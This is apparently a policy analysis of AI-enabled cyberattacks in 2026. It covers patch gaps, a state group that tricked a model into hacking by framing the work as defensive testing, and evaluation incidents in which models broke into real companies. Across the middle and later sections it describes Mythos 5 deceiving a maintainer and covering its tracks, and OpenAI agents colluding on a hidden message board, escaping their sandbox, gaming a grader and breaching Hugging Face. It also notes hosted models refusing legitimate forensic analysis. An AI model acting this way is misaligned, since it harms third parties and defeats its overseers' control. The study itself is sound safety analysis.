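Price probably favors the attacker. A full-length run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. More attempts make up for some unreliability, but they won't help with a step that the model can never do.

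### What Glasswing's partners did with their head start

Glasswing's partners are close to the best case in the table. They got access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and most were using it within weeks. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

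Anthropic did not give a matching total for partners' repairs, but it published figures for open-source software it had scanned itself. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, including 1,094 serious ones. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

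The share of flaws with patches was even lower across all grades of severity. According to Anthropic's count for the same day, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 97 (6 percent) of the 1,596 flaws disclosed in 281 projects had patches.

These figures date from about six weeks after the launch, so they don't show how many flaws maintainers eventually fixed. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. It also thought its count missed some fixes that maintainers had made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and that some had asked it to slow down.

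Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average includes only finished patches, it is too low, because it leaves out slow repairs that were still unfinished on 22 May.

Companies using a weaker model fixed far more flaws. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference is largely because these companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. The flaws may also have been easier, since Anthropic says public models miss the most sophisticated ones. Even so, the speed of repair seems to have depended more on who controlled the code than on which model found the flaw.

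If patching kept to the industry's usual disclosure schedule, the partners had enough time to deal with flaws found at launch. The convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so that users have time to install the update. Suppose Mythos Preview found a flaw on launch day, 7 April. If the maintainer patched it in two weeks and users took the full 45 days to update, they were protected from it by early June. If the maintainer took all 90 days and users took another 45, they were protected by 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

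Flaws that entered the queue later had less margin. On 22 May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Even if it had reported them all that day, a maintainer who took the full 90 days would have finished the fix on 20 August, leaving users about a week to install it before the weights came out. A flaw that Mythos Preview discovered in June could easily have remained unfixed when the weights came out. GLM-5.3 may not have been able to find and exploit all of these flaws, and some attackers would have needed time to start using it.

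The repair can also help an attacker who has a weaker model. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish corrected code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacker's model doesn't have to be as capable as the one that found the flaw, because the published fix shows where the flaw was. The defenders' lead in discovery is then worth little unless the update reaches users very quickly.

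*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that some called "Black October", including flaws in PHP and in GitLab, a platform for managing code. Lambert cites reports that the emergency responders who handle such flaws were under strain, and he takes this as a sign that the system is working, since more people are trying to fix the internet's software. He may be right, but the number of disclosures can't show whether he is, because it rises when defenders search harder, whether or not they find flaws before attackers do.

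### Organizations that adopt late

Most organizations are less prepared than Glasswing's partners. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls the less prepared ones "trailing-edge organizations", which rely heavily on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

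Having a policy doesn't show how quickly a firm installs updates, since some firms without one may update promptly and some with one may ignore it. Even so, the figure compares badly with what the authorities now recommend. In December, the NCSC told organizations to patch within hours, not days, Help Net Security reports. It also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

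Many of these organizations have survived without good security because few people bother to attack them. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled labor has limited the number of attacks, since there are far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. Suppose breaking into a dental practice takes $3,000 of a criminal's time and brings in $1,000 on average, so the attack loses money. If a model can do most of the work for $100, the attack becomes profitable, even though the practice's security is no worse.

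The attacker in this example can use a cheap model instead of a frontier one, as long as it is good enough for a badly defended target. A lag of four or even seven months therefore gives the practice little protection. If the practice's own delay is six months or more, it would also have no lead over such an attacker, or only a very small one.

The dental practice can still benefit from suppliers like Microsoft getting early access, as long as it installs their patches. That probably works for a standard operating system with automatic updates, but it works less well for an old program that nobody maintains or a system the practice can't restart during the day.

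Murphy and Stone also question a more hopeful result from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found in 2019 that when both sides invest more in a contest over software flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. A fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps looking can eventually find them all. Murphy and Stone reply that many companies don't invest until after a serious attack. The attacker's investment rises while these companies' investment stays the same, so they never reach the stage at which defenders benefit.

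They wrote before Mythos Preview existed, and early access programs and subsidies may have helped some of these organizations since. But they argue that catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough, because attackers will be able to exploit new flaws sooner than they can now.

### When the attacker is ahead of every defender

Only a minority of defenders therefore have the lead, those who get new models early and can get fixes installed before attackers catch up. Even they lose it when the attacker is also at the frontier. Against an equal model, a Glasswing partner with no adoption delay has a ratio of 1. Against a model three months ahead of release, the partner's ratio is 0.64, and an organization with a six-month adoption delay has a ratio of 0.27.

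The assumed three months falls between the six weeks that Mythos Preview spent in internal use and GPT-4's six months. For those two periods, the formula gives ratios of 0.82 and 0.41, even if the defender adopts every model on the day it comes out.

These ratios may make the problem look smaller than it is. Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in version 148 of its Firefox browser. It then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in version 150, more than ten times as many as in version 148, according to Anthropic. The two models came out about two months apart, which by the formula makes the newer one only 1.3 times as capable. Some of the difference may be because Mozilla searched harder the second time. But Mozilla was about as prompt as a defender can be, and after one round of AI-assisted checking, Firefox still contained hundreds of flaws that the next model could find. An attacker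 with Mythos Preview's abilities could have looked for them before Mozilla had the model.

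## How can an attacker be at the frontier?

An attacker can match or beat the defenders' best model in several ways. A person can misuse a model that its developer has released, or get into a restricted one without permission. A government can use a model built by a developer in its own country. A model can also attack on its own while its developer is still training or testing it, as happened in most of the cases that came to light in 2026.

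### Misusing a hosted model

The simplest way for an attacker to be at the frontier is to open an account with a frontier developer. When a developer releases its best model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, so L is zero. The defenders-first premise then fails, and the weaker-attacker premise holds only to the extent that the model's safeguards work.

The model's safeguards did not work well enough in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that the operators built a framework around Anthropic's commercial coding agent and persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing. They aimed it at roughly thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.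 The model surveyed the targets, broke in, collected credentials, moved through the networks and sorted what it had stolen. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

Saxe expects attackers to avoid hosted models because the provider will catch them. The risk of detection did not deter this group, and Anthropic caught it only after it had broken into some of its targets. The model also overstated its findings and invented some results, so its operators had to check them by hand.

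L is zero only if the public gets the best released model. Since April 2026 the public often hasn't had the best model for hacking, because Glasswing's partners and OpenAI's approved defenders have access to more hacking capability than ordinary customers do. An attacker with an ordinary account is then behind those defenders but level with everyone else. In this case differential access works as its supporters intend, as long as attackers don't get into the restricted programs.

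### Getting into a restricted model

A handful of users in a private online forum gained access to Glasswing's model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the project, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked details of Anthropic's past practices, Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks later they were still using it, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

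Glasswing's partners never had a head start over this group, which means L was zero. Most of the partners needed weeks to begin using the model, so the group may well have been ahead of them in practice. The main reason nobody was harmed seems to be that the group was not interested in hacking.

Anthropic could still cut these users off, because the model ran on servers it could control. It could not cut off someone running stolen weights, just as developers cannot cut off people running open-weight models on their own hardware. If the weights were stolen before release, L would be negative. Running a model of that size takes a lot of expensive hardware, so stolen weights would probably be more useful to a state than to a small criminal group.

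### A state with a leading developer

Some governments could get a frontier model without stealing it. The United States and China host the leading developers and control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Either government might persuade or compel a domestic developer to share a model before its release, which would make L zero or negative if that model was at the frontier. The defenders-first premise would then fail for defenders abroad, though it might hold for domestic companies the government chose to help.

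Released Chinese models lag the frontier by roughly four to seven months. The real gap may be smaller, since Chinese developers can also have internal models that outsiders have not tested. But the GTG-1002 group used an American model, which suggests that in 2025 it had no Chinese model it preferred for the job. There is little public evidence about this kind of attacker, and governments have good reason not to release more.

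A government can also affect the lag by taking models away from defenders. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers had to use older models while the two were disabled. Anyone who still had the withdrawn models, or equally capable ones, would have been ahead of those customers without improving their own technology.

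### A model that attacks before its release

Every released model was first an internal model. During that time, it may be more capable than any model outside defenders can use. L is then negative, and its size is the number of months until someone releases an equally capable model. Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks and GPT-4 for six months, but these figures exclude training, when an unfinished version may already be able to attack. A model that its developer never intends to release, such as Model 2, can stay ahead until another company releases one that matches it.

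Both premises fail during this period. Developers are also testing how well the model can hack, which they need to know before deciding how to release it. They tell it to break into systems, often with some of its safeguards off.

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face during such a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. It found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, and disclosed this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

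All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security firm that later tested GLM-5.3. In each exercise, Claude had to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. It also stated that Claude had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models had their safety training but not the classifiers that come with the released versions. They were autonomous attackers in the sense used here, because people had told them to attack a fictional target and nobody had chosen the real targets.

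Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, according to Anthropic's July account. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in four runs it attacked the real one. It took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records. In every run it recognized at some point that the company was real but continued, apparently because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

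Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It needed an account to do this, and at one point tried to find money for a phone number so it could register an email address. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

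An internal Anthropic research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not intend the model for general release. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied that incident less closely but doesn't think it was worse than the others.

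When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three affected organizations. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Other developers and a government tester

The faulty exercises affected other developers too. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test by Irregular. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed the company's internal systems. The same week, OpenAI reported that its models had hacked an institution's website. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a source who said this happened in the same Irregular exercise as Anthropic's incidents and was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

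In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. It guessed a password to get into a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and used credentials found in public repositories to enter the other two, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real and that it did no damage. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google informed the companies and the federal authorities. The public did not learn of the incidents until September. Google confirmed them publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

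AISI, by contrast, had connected its test to the internet on purpose, to find out what the models could do with the resources a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

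In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

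The models in these cases were not all ahead of the ones defenders could use:

| Attack | Model | Likely lag, L |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic test, January | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Zero or slightly negative |
| Anthropic test, probably April | Opus 4.7 before release | Positive if Glasswing had begun |
| Anthropic test, April or later | Mythos 5 before release | Negative |
| Anthropic test, April or later | Internal research model | Zero or negative |
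| Google test, May | Gemini, version undisclosed | Unknown |
| Meta test, disclosed in August | Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown |
| AISI test, July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after release | About zero |

An unreleased model can still be behind the best model defenders have. If Opus 4.7 had attacked after 7 April but before its release, Glasswing's partners would already have had the stronger Mythos Preview, so L would be positive. But a company outside the program would still have faced a model better than any it could get.

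These cases are weaker evidence that the attackers' extra capability mattered. Anthropic says that in the three incidents it disclosed in July, Claude got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords and did not find or use any complex flaw. Gemini guessed a password and used exposed logins. Older models could probably have done much of this, so the victims' ordinary security failings may have mattered more than the sign of L. The attack on Hugging Face is a better test because the models used a zero-day to escape their test environment.

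No model in these cases seems to have been trying to gain lasting independence. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. AISI's worst case was more troubling because the model deceived people and tried to cover up what it had done. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. But the agents were still trying to solve the challenge, and none of them attacked AISI's systems or tried to break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in.

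### Were these just badly run tests?

The strongest reason to discount the record is that people made avoidable mistakes. NPR (2026) attributed the Meta case to human error and said the model had not hacked its way out. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. *Sovereign by necessity?* similarly argues that talk of models going rogue in the Hugging Face case shifts blame away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

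On this view, the problem is temporary, and careless mistakes are a reason to tighten security but hardly a reason to revise a theory of cyber defense. Developers can disconnect their test networks, write clearer prompts and watch the runs in real time. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior, and AISI is adding controls on where its agents can connect.

Much of this is right, but Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its defense. In September it said it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which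 a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

The internal model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model kept attacking in most cases when Anthropic re-ran the transcript. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulated results carry over to the real internet. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities. These models instead treated the real world as a test, or claimed to.

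Monitoring may not be a complete fix either. One of Anthropic's new monitors checks a model's written reasoning for reckless behavior after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Anthropic's live monitors and Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped the incident, but developers deliberately switch classifiers off in these tests.

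The intrusions also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the January intrusion in August, and Google learned in late July about intrusions from May. Four leading developers had trusted the same contractor to keep the exercise isolated, and its faulty setup affected all of them. AISI did not make this mistake with its network but still had an incident, because it had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough as models improved. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high", because a more capable model could reach critical infrastructure or financial systems.

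Even if developers fix all of this, the objection is mainly about how often such attacks will happen, while the frontier-lead assumption is about who can attack and with what. The security company that lost its credentials to Mythos 5 faced the same model whether it attacked out of malice, confusion or carelessness. Better testing would make such attackers rarer, which matters a great deal to how much a company should spend preparing for them, but it would not give the company an equally capable model when such an attacker does appear.

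### How long would an escaped model stay ahead?

None of the Claude models copied itself out of Anthropic's control. Suppose a future model does, and it is three months ahead of the best released model when it leaves. It would no longer have a developer to improve it, while released models would keep getting better. If they improve at a steady pace, L rises by one month every month.

Three months after its escape, the model is only equal to the best released one. After six months L is 3, and by the earlier formula a defender who adopts new models at once is 1.6 times as capable as the escaped model. An organization that adopts them six months late is only 0.64 times as capable at that point, and catches up nine months after the escape. Stolen weights would lose their lead in the same way.

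This is some comfort to a fast defender, but only if better models keep coming out and nobody improves the escaped model, either by training it further or by connecting it to a newer hosted one. If developers hold better models back because of their hacking ability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, the escaped model stays ahead for longer.

A short lead may also give an attacker enough time. The malicious package from Mythos 5 reached 15 systems in an hour, and Anthropic's test runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model with a three-month lead would have time for many such attacks before defenders had an equally capable one. A model attacking from inside its developer's systems doesn't need to keep its lead for long, because the developer will soon be testing a better model that outside defenders don't have either.

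## What happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face while taking a hacking test at OpenAI. Each agent was a running copy of a model with tools such as a command line. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack ended.

The three main accounts of the attack come from Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team, each of which saw different parts of it. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models had attacked it, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which gives a detailed timeline, on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, covers the test, the models' training and the company's response. The outside team read the agents' messages and written reasoning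 for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of its members work for METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

### The test

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must build a working attack that exploits it. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", hidden data that it should only be able to read by breaking in. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

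OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package store on its internal network. All the agents shared this store, which ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, about 22 percent, and the benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible. An agent with an impossible task could give up or look for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among the 198 unsolved ones. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to join in.

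Most of the attackers were copies of an internal-only model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Its training had also accidentally rewarded some cheating. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI's later review found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often over one of its training runs.

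### The message board

Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file asked any other agent that found the file to upload it. Two weeks later, agents used information from these notes to reach the internet through the store, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

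On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents used the store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that someone had administrator access, and they took the store offline. They rebuilt it with new restrictions and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

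Agents were reaching the internet again by the first minutes of 8 July, and later that day they set up a new board. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched by OpenAI had used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and the agents it chose often delegated parts of their work to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the rest could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. The lag, L, compares one model with another, so it leaves out the advantage the attackers gained by working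 together.

The group mainly tried to fool the program that graded the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They didn't rely on this, because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check, in which the grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving OpenAI's network.

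Hugging Face and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents went further. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) concludes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, which would mean they broke into another company largely to get past a check that did not exist. The second explanation is better supported, because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions. Many of the agents were also already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

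### From OpenAI's network to Hugging Face's servers

On 9 July, agents found a way to send requests to the outside world on a large scale. OpenAI's network controls had blocked one agent's direct attempt, so the agent went through the package store, using a zero-day different from the flaw OpenAI had dealt with a few days earlier.

The agents then set up a base outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application open to the internet with no login, and the agents took it over and ran commands from there. Modal's own platform was not breached. The agents also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a login exposed in a public archive. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in July its models had got into four accounts at four services.

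On 10 July, one agent found working logins for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, a Saturday, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, including credentials for the company's own systems. After a second agent repeated this, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part.

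That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one worker, a server process that handles datasets, to administrator access across several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 workers, entered the company's internal network and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private data from a related hacking benchmark. On 13 July they proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private programs, but it never became part of the program.

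Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, much of it from logs they had left on their outside base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them, or 44 percent, to 11 July. Forlini reports that most of the actions failed. The failures mattered little to the attackers, because hundreds of agents were trying different routes and posting any success on the board for the others to use.

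The damage was small compared with the access the agents had. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and had not altered any public model or dataset. Adrien Carreira, one of its engineers, noted that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents' goals therefore seem to have limited the damage more than the defenses did. An attacker who wanted to delete data or plant malicious code could have done much more damage with the same access.

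Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, when the attack was already losing strength. A large share of the agents had stopped running around the start of 12 July, including all the coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. The agents had also found little that helped them with the grader. Hugging Face may have had an easier job removing the agents than it would have had a day and a half earlier.

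### Did the agents know what they were doing?

Forlini wrote in July that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. Outsiders later gained access to the agents' reasoning, which contradicts this. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they thought the board's research would be useful to many agents and were generally inclined to help their peers.

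This makes it a clearer case of misalignment than Anthropic's incidents, in which the models seem to have assumed that a real company was part of the exercise. The instructions for ExploitGym told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and the agents worked hard to get around that rule. But an agent on the board also received requests and assignments from other agents, and it may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together when they have an official tool for it, which could explain why they cooperated so readily without one.

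These findings depend heavily on the outside team, whose access was unusually good but limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which they estimate cover a little over 90 percent of the activity of agents on the board from 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

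OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It used that power to limit how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote and to withhold some details of how it had trained the internal model. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not run the internal model themselves because OpenAI had shut it down. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or the later break-in to its own systems. So they can confirm much of what OpenAI reported about the agents' behavior, but not its account of how its staff performed.

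The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described the proposed change to Hugging Face's private program without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the AI analysts had lied, but doubt they would have noticed. The counts of messages and agents are probably about right, but the descriptions of motives are less certain and may be too charitable.

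### Which models did each side have?

According to OpenAI, the internal model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI never intended to release it. In July, the company had described the model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both descriptions can be true, since two models of the same size can differ in ability if they are trained differently. L was probably negative, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured by how much.

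Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on the internal model and 5 percent on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. After another agent had shown how to run commands on a Hugging Face worker, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent did the same on a different worker. It got some information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. This suggests that a released model can repeat a method that other agents have found. The incident is poor evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have found the method itself, because so few of the attacking agents ran on it.

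| Who | Model | Compared with the best released model |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the attacking agents | OpenAI's internal model | Probably ahead, by an unknown amount |
| About 5 percent of the attacking agents | GPT-5.6 Sol, safeguards reduced | About equal |
| Hugging Face, detecting the intrusion | Not named in its disclosure | Unknown |
| Hugging Face, first attempt at analysis | Anthropic's hosted Opus and Fable | At or near it, but they refused much of the work |
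| Hugging Face, completed analysis | GLM-5.2, on its own servers | About five months behind |
| Wijk and colleagues, later analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber classifiers off | About equal |

The attackers' skill mattered more here than in the other incidents of 2026. The agents found zero-days in the package store and weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets. But they also relied on ordinary carelessness, including the exposed logins and the unprotected application at Modal. A weaker attacker could have exploited these lapses but might not have managed the other steps.

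### How Hugging Face found the intrusion and reconstructed it

Hugging Face uses language models to pick out the few security alerts that matter. It credits this system with connecting several signals and showing that someone had broken in. The company has good reason to advertise its use of AI, but the basic claim is credible because it announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

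Hugging Face did not detect the attack especially quickly. The first server exposed its credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, almost 58 hours later. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a weekend alert took longer to reach someone in July, though the company's disclosure does not include the time of the alert.

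Hugging Face next had to analyze thousands of recorded commands to find out what the agents had done. It first sent the logs to hosted frontier models. Forlini identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused much of the work. The attack commands in the logs triggered the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Yacine Jernite, who leads machine learning at Hugging Face, said that the hosted models were also slower and more expensive, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

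Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The team used it to decode most of the commands the agents had encrypted, build a timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. No stolen credentials left the company's systems during the analysis, whereas using a hosted model would have sent them outside.

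In July, GLM-5.2 was roughly five months behind the frontier at cyber tasks. By the earlier formula, a defender using it is 0.48 times as capable as an attacker using the best released model, and the internal model was probably stronger than the best released one. GLM-5.2 still did the job. The formula measures skill at hacking tasks, and reading the record of an attack is easier than devising the attack. Hugging Face also knew how its own systems worked and had many of the agents' logs.

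It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 helped stop the attack. Mint reports that Jernite told CNBC the team used the model to analyze the attack and was able to contain it "very quickly". EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places the model's work after the security team had contained the intrusion. The later date seems more likely, because Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis, and the company was already acting to stop the agents when it recovered the logs from their outside base.

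Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of refusals inside OpenAI. Cyber classifiers interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers off, which they call crucial for their work. They had OpenAI staff nearby to make an exception, while Hugging Face, in an emergency, used the capable model it could run without asking anyone. This difference raises the policy question of who should get such exceptions.

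### Why OpenAI found out so late

OpenAI was in a much better position than Hugging Face to discover the attack. It had the strongest models, including the one that was attacking. The agents ran on its machines and wrote out their reasoning in records OpenAI could read. It also had warnings from the alerts of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and 5 July, six days before it.

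OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public disclosure. On 17 July it contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Nobody there had yet connected the attack with OpenAI's agents.

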